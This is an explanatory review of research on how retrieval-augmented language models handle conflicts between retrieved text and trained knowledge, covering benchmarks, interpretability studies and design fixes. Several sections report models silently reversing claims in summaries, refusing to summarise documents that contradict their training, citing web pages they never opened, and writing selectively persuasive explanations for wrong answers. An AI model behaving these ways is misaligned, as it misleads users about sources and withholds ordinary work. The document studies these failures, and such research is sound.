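For *FaithEval*, a Salesforce benchmark, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took about 1,000 school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong answer to each. One question asks which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water. The false text describes iron-like compounds in the cells of wood, and FaithEval counts "wood is magnetic" as the correct answer.

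GPT-4o answered 96.3 per cent of these questions correctly with no text. With the false text, it gave the answer that the text supported only 47.5 per cent of the time, even though it was instructed to use only the context. People could find the supported answer in 95 per cent of a sample, so the text was clear enough. This kind of instruction mostly worked in Canedo's tests, but it evidently works less well when the text contradicts elementary science. The task is also a little unfair, because the question is about the real world and the true explanation is among the options.

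FaithEval rewards a model for repeating a false claim from a passage it was given, and ClashEval penalises the same behaviour. A model that answers "wood is magnetic" gains a point for context adherence in FaithEval, while a model that repeats a false dose loses a point for accuracy in ClashEval. A higher score on either benchmark doesn't mean that a model's sources better explain its answers.

The newest results, from November 2026, cover GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) started with 150 university-level questions on health, psychology and economics. They kept the 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time without help. A language model then wrote a document supporting the wrong answer. In one case, a patient with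 a stab wound to the chest needs fluid drained from around the heart, but the document argues for draining the space around the lungs and cites a trauma manual.

The models mostly chose the false document's answer on these questions and on a set taken from Xie and colleagues' work, but they mostly did not on FaithEval's questions. Since the same models were tested on all three sets, FaithEval's low figures probably reflect how far-fetched its claims are. Newer models can still be misled by a well-written false document, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three.

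Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether the models told the user about the conflict, and only about a third of the answers did. Models that mentioned the conflict usually also kept the right answer, but this is a correlation, and having learned the fact well in training could explain both. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict noticeably more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, but many chat products hide that reasoning by default.

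In a second experiment, the models had to use the document in a task, such as adding it to an emergency department's protocol. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The same five models, rather than doctors or economists, rated the documents' plausibility. Even so, the pattern is worrying, because users are least likely to catch plausible errors.

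### Summaries that change the source

So far, the model has had to answer questions about the world, for which it may reasonably use what it learned in training, whereas a summary should only report what is in the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, from October 2026, tests whether models summarize a document faithfully when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents, about 264 words each, that present a claim as the finding of a large study. The two documents in a pair use the same template. One contains a claim that fits what models have learned to accept, and the other contains an opposing claim. Some claims concern health misinformation or social bias, where developers train models to be careful. Others concern plain facts and mathematics, and a third group concerns matters of opinion,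 on which a model has no firm view. An automatic judge then decided whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary could still pass if it added a separate, open disclaimer. The measure is

gap = (share reported as written, confirming claims) − (share reported as written, opposing claims)

Zahraei and colleagues call this a gap in faithfulness, though in the sense of context adherence.

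All the models tested had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the prompt simply asked for a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting about 99 per cent of confirming claims as written and 66.7 per cent of opposing ones. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

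The gap includes many changes that a reader would notice, although the paper describes them as silent. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6 per cent of the opposing documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim in 46.9 per cent. A single figure is not very informative when it combines refusals, which annoy users, with silent reversals, which deceive them.

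Silent reversals may also be rarer outside the laboratory. Given a plain request to summarise 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models altered or declined to report 37.2 to 45.7 per cent of them. Only two of 4,592 responses, including those from runs with written reasoning, were silent reversals. Most of the changes weakened the claim, for example by turning "confirmed" into "alleged".

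A silent reversal is a difficult case for the tests in this field. An ablation test would show complete dependence on the text, because deleting the document would leave the model with nothing to summarise, even though the sentence that the reader takes for the document's conclusion did not come from the document.

Zahraei and colleagues think the cause lies in the training that comes after a model has first learned from large amounts of text. The stages of this training include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of responses where developers have marked one as better. Zahraei and colleagues offer three main kinds of evidence for this.

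- *Stages.* The gap of the largest Tulu 3 model was 4.2 points after fine-tuning and 31.2 after DPO. On safety topics, silent reversals rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent.
- *Removing safety data.* They retrained a smaller model without the safety examples. On safety topics, the share of summaries that reported the claim as written rose by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.
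- *Changing the preferences.* They rebuilt the pairs so that accurate summaries of opposing documents counted as the better responses. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

The first comparison identifies the stage where the gap arises, but not what in that stage causes it, since a great deal changes between two stages. The second is a proper intervention, and it shows that safety examples cause some of the problem on safety topics but little of the overall gap, which apparently comes in large part from ordinary disagreement with what the model knows. The third shows that preferences can reduce the gap, but not that the original preferences created it.

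Some evidence also goes against the simplest explanation, that developers' preferences reward a model for overriding its sources. Zahraei and colleagues examined the program that scores responses in Tulu 3's training and found that it preferred the accurate summary in 97.4 per cent of pairs on matters of opinion and in a smaller majority, 78.6 per cent, on safety topics. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO itself from that of the data it used.

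### What happens inside the model

Counting answers shows which source prevailed, but not how. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how the two sources compete inside GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 such prompts, all about facts that the model completed correctly without the first sentence. With that sentence included, the model gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96 per cent of cases.

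GPT-2 processes text in 12 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which works on each word separately. Each block adds something to the score of every possible next word. For each block, Ortu and colleagues computed

Δ = (amount added to the score of "Google") − (amount added to the score of "Apple")

A positive Δ means the block favours the text over memory. "Google" began to score higher than "Apple" after the fifth layer, and the attention blocks contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward blocks did. Some attention heads had the opposite effect, mostly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

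These scores measure what each block adds, but later blocks may cancel it, so the scores don't establish what would happen if a block were removed. Ortu and colleagues also intervened by multiplying a few of the attention weights that link the end of the prompt to earlier words. This substantially strengthened the true answer, which is causal evidence that those links help determine which answer the model gives.

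It is less clear how far this applies to a modern retrieval system. The word "Redefine" practically instructs the model to accept the false statement, which a retrieved passage doesn't do. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. A few components may therefore not be enough to show whether a current model is using the retrieved text or what it learned in training.

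*ReDeEP* (2024) applied a similar division to retrieval, distinguishing "copying heads", which carry information from the retrieved text, from "knowledge" feed-forward blocks, which add information from memory. The copying heads picked up the retrieved information more accurately, and the feed-forward blocks added less from memory, when the model knew the true answer than when it made something up. This comparison is correlational, because the two sets of answers came from different questions. The paper also proposes strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward blocks. Ortu and colleagues' results suggest that the division is too simple, since attention blocks in GPT-2 carried most of the information about both the false word and the true one.

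*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) presents evidence against the idea that a retrieval system's mistakes come from the model's memory overriding the text. The researchers drew "attribution graphs" for a small Llama 3 model as it answered questions that required several passages. In these graphs, which are unrelated to knowledge graphs, each node is a word, and each link estimates how much one word's internal representation contributed to another's. To compute the links, the researchers replaced parts of the model with a simpler approximation and held the model's attention weights fixed.

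The study compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each of three benchmarks. In the graphs of correct answers, information passed through longer chains and the links were denser. In the graphs of wrong answers, influence was concentrated in a few words. On a further 667 questions, with both helpful and distracting passages, the model tended to process the question less and draw on the passages earlier when it answered wrongly. It seems to have used text that looked relevant before it had identified what the question required.

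These differences are all correlational. Harder questions may produce both tangled graphs and wrong answers, even if neither causes the other. Guo and colleagues therefore also changed the model's attention while it answered. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In the later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, a gain of about 34 correct answers.

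This is causal evidence that attention affects accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the three changes helped. Comparing them with equally large changes in arbitrary places would have made the evidence more convincing. The experiment does show that more influence from the retrieved text isn't always better, but it didn't test text that contradicts what the model learned in training, so it can't show how models handle that conflict.

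### Does a conflict show what happens without one?

Suppose a model answers "Berlin" when given an accurate passage and "Bonn" when given an altered one. The altered passage clearly controlled the second answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the accurate passage controlled the first.

When a conflict experiment ranks models by how much they rely on retrieved text, it can put them in the wrong order. A model that uses the passage only when it contradicts the model's memory would follow every false passage and get a perfect score for reliance, even though it answers from memory whenever the two agree. A model that takes every answer from the passage unless the passage contains something absurd would score zero if the researchers' false facts were all absurd.

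Real models are unlikely to be so extreme, but contradictions do affect how they respond. GPT-4o gave the dose it had learned in training when the document's dose was far off, and the models in Luo and colleagues' study sometimes pointed out the problem. A passage that agrees with what a model learned in training would not prompt either response.

Small, believable edits are better evidence than large ones that a model also uses the document when it is correct. If a model answers 1977 instead of 1976 whenever the document is edited to say so, it probably also uses the document when the year is right. Even so, it might have been able to produce the right year from memory alone, as Abbas and colleagues' model could for many of the claims in which it adopted a false number.

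A conflict experiment tests whether a system's answers change when its documents change, which is what an operator who corrects a document wants to know. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know why the system gave a particular answer with the documents as they were.

### When resisting the text is right

A model is sometimes right to depart from the retrieved text. A medical assistant should not recommend 300 mg of olanzapine because of a misprint, for example. A model that compares the retrieved text with what it learned in training has some protection against errors and deliberate falsehoods in the document collection.

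The same habit causes errors when the model's memory is wrong. In ClashEval, models kept a wrong remembered answer in 4 to 7 per cent of cases where the document was right. These figures may understate the problem for facts that have changed since training, because a correct update can be as implausible as an error, given what the model learned. Outdated web pages create the opposite problem, because the model's memory may be newer than the text.

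Whether a model should resist the retrieved text also depends on the request. Someone who asks for the correct dose wants the true figure, but someone who asks what a leaflet recommends wants the leaflet's figure, even if it is wrong. Zahraei and colleagues' standard seems right for the second request. The model should report the leaflet's figure and may express disagreement separately.

A model that discloses the conflict can serve both people. "The leaflet gives 300 mg, but the usual maximum is much lower" is a better explanation than a bare citation because it separates what the document contains from what the model adds. Asking models to do this isn't enough to make them do it reliably. Zahraei and colleagues told fifteen models to report documents without adding any knowledge or opinion, and five then reported them less accurately. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often handled the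 conflict well by adding a disclaimer, which the instruction forbade. In FaithEval, an instruction to answer "conflict" when documents disagreed lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary documents from 90 to 85 per cent.

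## When does retrieved text mislead the model or its reader?

Retrieved text can lead a model to a worse answer than it would have given without the text, and it can give the reader a false idea of why the model answered as it did. These harms often occur separately. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which university George H. W. Bush attended, and it correctly answered Yale. When they added a passage about Bush's presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, it answered "Texas A&M University". The passage misled the model, but a reader who saw it beside the answer would have a good explanation of the mistake. If the model had instead recalled "Yale" and cited a page it never used, the answer would be right, but the reader would be wrong about where it came from.

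### Rare facts and famous ones

How much retrieval helps depends on what the model has already learned in training. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, because people who could see the relevant text did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents for a sample of questions. It did much worse on the questions that had originally had many such documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference.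 Current models have learned far more facts than BLOOM did, but some facts will still have appeared rarely or never in their training data.

Maekawa and colleagues tested ten models on 14,837 questions and used mentions in Wikipedia to estimate how common each fact was. A retrieved passage helped GPT-3.5 with rare facts. On its own, it placed the novelist Ellen Litman at Stanford, but with a passage about her it correctly named the University of Pittsburgh. For the most common facts, GPT-3.5 did worse with a passage than without one. Bad passages caused the worse results, since every model in the study improved when given a passage chosen to support the right answer.

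BM25, a search program that matches words, did worst on questions about rarely mentioned facts about famous subjects, finding a passage containing the answer for fewer than 60 per cent of them. Many passages mention someone like Bush, but far fewer mention where he studied.

The accuracy figures overstate how often a passage replaces a correct answer the model would have given without it. GPT models often replied that the passage didn't contain the information, which counted as a wrong answer even though it may have been true. Maekawa and colleagues also tried retrieving text only where their counts suggested that the model needed it, and this improved accuracy by up to 10.1 per cent. A developer could do the same for public facts, but would have to guess how common each fact was in the training data.

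### Passages that resemble an answer

A retriever may pick a passage on the right subject that contains something resembling the answer but not the answer itself. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) pair the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" with a passage about Lincoln's eldest son, born on 1 August 1843. A model that takes the first birth date it finds will give the son's instead of Lincoln's.

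To measure this danger, they ask a model to answer from a single irrelevant passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. For a question *q* and a passage *p*,

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the passage scores 0.7.

Amiraz and colleagues tested seven open models on about 4,700 questions. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting on average than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Better search finds more of the useful passages, but the irrelevant ones that remain are the easiest to mistake for an answer.

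The score counts any answer as a sign of distraction, including a correct one from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that memory affects the scores of all passages for a question about equally, so comparisons between passages are still fair. The effect may not be quite equal, since a passage about Lincoln's family could prompt a model to recall Lincoln's birthday when a passage about cheese would not. But they also report that when the prompt included a correct passage too, higher-scoring passages lowered accuracy more than lower-scoring ones, which correct recall can't explain.

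Unrelated text seems to do much less harm. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how well models understand documents, sums up earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. Canedo's graph facts from unrelated questions did almost no harm.

Training models on especially distracting passages helps somewhat. Amiraz and colleagues found that it made accuracy up to 7.5 per cent higher than training on ordinary search results did. Ablation should explain the remaining errors fairly well, because removing the passage about Lincoln's son, for example, should make the wrong date disappear.

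### Relevant text without the answer

Even a passage that isn't misleading may lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it gives enough information for a plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a page that wrongly names Bonn as Germany's capital is sufficient for the question "What is the capital of Germany?"

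*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that names CERN is sufficient to answer the question, while one that explains what a 404 error is and lists its usual causes is clearly relevant but insufficient.

Joren and colleagues tested five models on 115 questions whose contexts people had labelled as sufficient or insufficient. The table gives the results for four of the models in per cent.

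| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude gave two wrong answers when the context was sufficient and 19 when it was insufficient. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so the differences between models are uncertain. All of these models date from 2024.

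Models also abstained less often when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100 per cent of questions without retrieval and 18.6 per cent with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence. But much of the drop may be what a developer would want. The figures apparently come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77.4 per cent of the contexts contained enough information to answer the question.

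Rashtchian and Juan report a more alarming comparison, in which Gemma's share of wrong answers rose from 10.2 per cent with no context to 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. The second figure seems to cover only the questions whose context was insufficient. Those questions may be harder than the rest, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the added text.

On larger benchmarks, the strongest models answered correctly 35 to 62 per cent of the time even when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, some came entirely from the model's memory, and others combined memory with the retrieved text. For example, one question is about the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the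 model has to recall the role from memory. A citation of that text would therefore support only part of the reasoning.

### Asking the same question with and without the key fact

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a model answers correctly when its context contains the key information and abstains when that information is missing. Its benchmark has 3,344 pairs of contexts. The two contexts in a pair are nearly the same, but in one of them the researchers removed, replaced or blurred the key information. Because the model is tested on both contexts with the same question, it can't do well by always answering or always abstaining.

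They tested 39 open-weight models with a prompt that required them to answer only from the context. Of these, 35 were clearly more likely to answer when they should have abstained than to abstain when they should have answered. The table gives average results in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | Right with the key information | Abstained without it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with written reasoning | 78.4 | 82.7 | 64.4 |
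| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 77.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without written reasoning | 78.5 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with written reasoning | 81.4 | 43.4 | 33.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 87.8 | 32.4 |

The best model did both correctly for 64.4 per cent of pairs. A quarter of this average comes from contexts that contradict real-world facts, which is another reason a model might not give the answer in the text. Without those contexts, the best model scores 69.8 per cent. Written reasoning had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3.6-27B much worse at abstaining but helped Qwen3.5-9B.

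All the models sometimes gave the right answer without the key information, and in most model families the larger ones did so more often. Zhang and colleagues call this leakage from the model's internal knowledge, though some of these answers could also be guesses. Leakage may be welcome to a user who wants the right answer, but the displayed context then doesn't account for that answer.

A model can easily seem to recognise insufficient text when it is responding to something else. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on complete contexts from multi-step questions and incomplete contexts from single-step questions. It then abstained on 61.7 per cent of single-step questions whose context contained the answer, up from 6.0 per cent before training. When they swapped the question types, it abstained on 95.6 per cent of the multi-step questions that it should have answered. The model had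 apparently learned to recognise the type of question. Training on each question with both complete and incomplete contexts worked much better, and raised the share of single-step pairs with both responses correct from 39.5 to 75.3 per cent.

### Outdated answers and unopened pages

Models often repeat believable errors from deliberately false documents. Web text can also be wrong because it is out of date, and a search may return both the old fact and the new one. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni studied this in October 2026 with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as football transfers, company revenues and warnings on drug labels.

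In a test dated 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing PayPal's own site. The answer was out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

Luna opened no page in 53.6 per cent of the episodes in which it used its normal web search. It answered from the list of results, which shows a title, an address and a short extract for each page. Even when such an answer is right, its citation can mislead the reader, because only those few lines of the cited page can have influenced the answer. A reader who follows the citation sees a whole article, most of which was never in the model's input.

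Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same fixed list of ten results for each fact, which always included a page with the current value. Luna now opened no page in only 9.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 2.6 to 76.0 per cent for the open-weight configurations. The table pools the results for all seven.

| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
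|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was outdated | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Cited page contradicted the answer | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer. Their label concerns whether the page supports the answer, not whether it caused the answer, so they would not flag an outdated page that agreed with an outdated answer.

The first row also shows only a correlation. The model that opened pages least often, qwen3-8b, was also the least accurate, so pooling the models exaggerates the link if qwen3-8b would have made more mistakes anyway. The subject matters too. For sports facts, the open models gave outdated answers in 20.2 per cent of episodes in which they opened no page. The snippets contained the new club for 72 per cent of these facts and the old one for 70 per cent, so they often contained both.

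A better test puts the right page directly into the prompt. Walters and colleagues took 50 athletes who had changed clubs and asked three models whether a claim naming the old club was accurate. The table gives the number of times each model wrongly agreed, out of its total replies.

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| List of search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
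| Current page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures, and putting the page in the prompt eliminated all of them. This is strong evidence that many errors occur because the model doesn't read the page. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of reading, since a model given the page also no longer has to choose among search results.

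In the qwen3-8b column, the model agreed with one outdated claim when it had no evidence and with 16 when it could search. It may reject most claims it can't check, including true ones. Searching raised its accuracy by 27 points across true and outdated claims on all subjects, and the other models gained even more. Retrieval can therefore be well worth using even though it introduces some errors.

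Another experiment used lists of statements in which one was out of date. Walters and colleagues reran 157 cases where a model had failed to identify the outdated statement, this time repeating the full question after each page the model opened. The models then got 41 right, though they might have got some of these right on a second attempt without the repetition.

Walters and colleagues examined a model's internal state to see why it might still give a player's old club with the new page in its prompt. They used the *logit lens*, which turns the state after each layer into scores for possible next words. They compared two prompts that both stated the player's old club as a fact, one of which also included the player's current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the page raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of qwen3-8b by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle United's by 6.0,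 and the model correctly answered Barcelona.

In failed cases, the page still raised the new club's score, but by less. For qwen3-8b, the new club's score rose by an average of 3.4, compared with 9.5 in successful cases, and the old club's score fell by 2.4, compared with 7.4. The new club's score was typically higher for several layers before the old club's overtook it near the end. In gemma-4-31b, the old club's score rose first and stayed ahead. A second method of reading the layers gave similar results.

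So a page can affect the model's internal scores without changing the answer. The researchers didn't alter anything inside the models, so these scores don't show that the old club's late rise produced the wrong answer. The old club was also in the prompt, so the model may have taken it from there rather than from memory.

### What citations do to readers

Readers could catch many outdated answers by opening the cited page. When Walters and colleagues asked models for an answer with sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers but only 6 of the 694 current ones.

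People rarely check citations, at least in the experiment that Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants were given relevant web pages, and others were given pages chosen at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and they counted as checking if they just moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

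Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The effect is modest, less than a fifth of the typical spread in people's ratings. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The effect of random citations is less clear. In the paper's statistical model, having citations raises trust by 0.39 points, but random citations carry a penalty of 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. Ding and colleagues say that trust increased even with random citations, but they report no separate test of this small gain.

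The penalty for random citations is odd, because they looked the same as relevant ones unless someone checked them. Participants checked them for only one answer in ten. The checked answers would have had to lose nearly three points each to produce an average penalty of 0.27, yet checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Chance differences between the groups of participants may explain much of the penalty. If so, random citations raised trust about as much as relevant ones, because people rarely checked them.

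Even the relevant citations came from a web search run after the chatbot had written its answer, so they could not have influenced it. The experiment therefore shows that people trust an answer somewhat more when it has citations that played no part in producing it. Ding and colleagues asked participants only how much they trusted the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that participants were wrong about where it came from.

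A written explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) chose a plausible wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and told three models to argue that it was correct. People rated how convincing the answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's.

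Only the first of these changes is large enough to matter much. The ratings before the explanation should have been about the same for all three models, since the questions and answers didn't change, but they differed by up to 0.78, more than any explanation changed them. The study also didn't test an empty or irrelevant explanation for comparison, so some of the rise may have come from asking people for the same rating twice.

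The models were told to persuade, and the experiment involved no retrieved text, so it can't show how often a retrieval system misleads people in this way, but it does show how the persuasion can work. By an automatic count, 79 per cent of GPT-4's explanations presented evidence selectively. Yet people rated these explanations 4.68 out of 5 on average for factual correctness, so a reader who checked them statement by statement might find little to object to.

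## Can a system be built so that its answer really rests on the retrieved text?

Such a system can be built, but the surest designs sacrifice coverage or accuracy. Jwa and colleagues' gated program could answer only from the graph, and it left most questions unanswered. Aglionby and Teufel's models lost much of their accuracy when information from the text could reach the answer only through the graph encoder. Developers who want to keep a general-purpose language model can take less drastic steps, either restricting what the model writes, changing how it picks each word, training it to rely on the text, or checking each answer afterwards.

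### Allowing only paths that exist

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, make it impossible for a model to write a path that isn't in the graph. Their system is the GCR that Dell'Oro tested with false facts, and it works like this:

1. A search program collects every path of up to two triples that starts from an entity in the question.
2. It stores the paths in a prefix tree, which records what can come next after any given beginning.
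3. A model trained for the task writes a path. At each step, the system gives zero probability to anything that doesn't continue a stored path. When the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a candidate answer.
4. A second, general-purpose model reads ten of these paths and candidates and writes the final answer.

For the question about the Elbe, the only entity the model can write after "Elbe → *country of mouth*" is Germany. If someone edits the graph to make Bonn the capital, the model has to end a path through *capital* with "Bonn", so the graph affects the path the model writes.

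But the first model doesn't receive the graph as input. The graph only blocks some continuations, and when several remain, the model chooses between them using the question and what it learned in training. As in Think-on-Graph, a remembered "Berlin" can guide the choice. The model may then choose any valid path that ends at Berlin, even one through *largest city*. Training may encourage this, because the training examples use the shortest path from the question's entities to the known answer, regardless of what that path means.

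Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it exists in the graph, so GCR, which restricts the model to such paths, scores 100 per cent by construction. When they removed the restriction, the share of correct answers on the complex questions of CWQ hardly changed, although only 48.1 per cent of those answers came with a path that existed. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote a path ending at Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer can't have come from the path. With the restriction, the model wrote a path ending at Mobile and gave the same answer, but it evidently didn't need a correct path to do so. On WebQSP, the restriction raised accuracy, so it sometimes helps the model find the answer as well as show a valid path.

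GCR needs two model calls and 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 11.6 calls and 16.1 seconds for Think-on-Graph. It guarantees that the path exists in the graph, which is a kind of support for each step, but not that the answer rests on that path. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) has the same limitation, since it applies the restriction one triple at a time and lets the model write freely in between. Terrenzi and colleagues' rules for agents also have this limitation, because they control what an agent may cite but not why it gives its answer.

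### Choosing the evidence before writing

With ordinary text, a system can choose its citations before it writes the answer. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have a model copy the relevant snippets from the documents, group them into a plan with one group per sentence, and then write each sentence from its group. The snippets in each group become that sentence's citations.

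Raters compared this with a system that cites whole documents as it writes. Both used Google's Gemini.

| | Question answering: evidence first | Question answering: cited while writing | Summaries: evidence first | Summaries: cited while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported | 94.4% | 87.6% | 79.9% | 89.3% |
| Time to check the citations | 35 s | 59 s | 22 s | 47 s |

The figure for summaries is lower partly because their citations point to snippets, and a snippet is less likely to support a sentence than a whole document is. However, readers could check these shorter citations in roughly half the time.

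Selecting snippets before writing the answer also rules out one kind of post-rationalisation, since the system can't search for a citation to match a finished sentence. But the question is already in the model's input when it selects snippets, so it can still post-rationalise by selecting ones that agree with an answer it learned in training.

The model can also draw on text outside the chosen snippets when it writes, because it sees them marked inside the documents with the surrounding text still there. Of 109 sentences that the raters judged unsupported, about 42 per cent had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the marked snippet. A stricter version could give the model only the snippets when it writes. Uncited text could then influence a sentence only through the selection of snippets or through earlier sentences. That would be a causal guarantee about the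 documents, though not about the model's parametric memory.

Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than writing an answer directly. If selecting, planning and writing each sentence are separate calls, a five-sentence answer takes seven calls. The version the raters saw combines planning and writing, so it needs only two calls.

### Amplifying the difference that the text makes

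*Context-aware decoding* changes how the model picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, with and without the retrieved text, and favour the words that the text made more likely:

new probability ∝ p(with text) × [p(with text) / p(without text)]^α

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 nothing changes.

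One of their examples asks how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA still answered "Two", which was right until 2022. Suppose the model's probabilities were as follows, with α = 1:

| Next word | Without text | With text | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60² / 0.80 = 0.45 | 0.36 |
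| Three | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40² / 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.64 |

The document moved the model towards "Three", but not far enough. The adjustment extends that movement until "Three" wins.

On Longpre and colleagues' questions with swapped names, the method raised the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, already followed the passage in 73.0 per cent of its answers, so it had less to gain and rose only to 77.1 per cent.

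Context-aware decoding increases the retrieved text's influence on the answer, mainly when the text disagrees with the model's memory. If the model gives "Berlin" the same probability with and without the passage, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the formula changes nothing. The method therefore doesn't make the answer depend more on the text in the hard case, where text and memory agree. It also treats the context as a whole, so it doesn't show which passage mattered.

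Amplifying every difference can do harm even when the text is correct. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with α = 1. When the text and the model's memory were both right, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 64.8 to 21.3 per cent. Some of the drop was due to strict marking, because the model followed "Sudan" with a sentence copied from the passage and only the bare name counted. Other errors were real, such as when a Qwen model shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander" because the method had also amplified a small difference in how likely the model was to stop.

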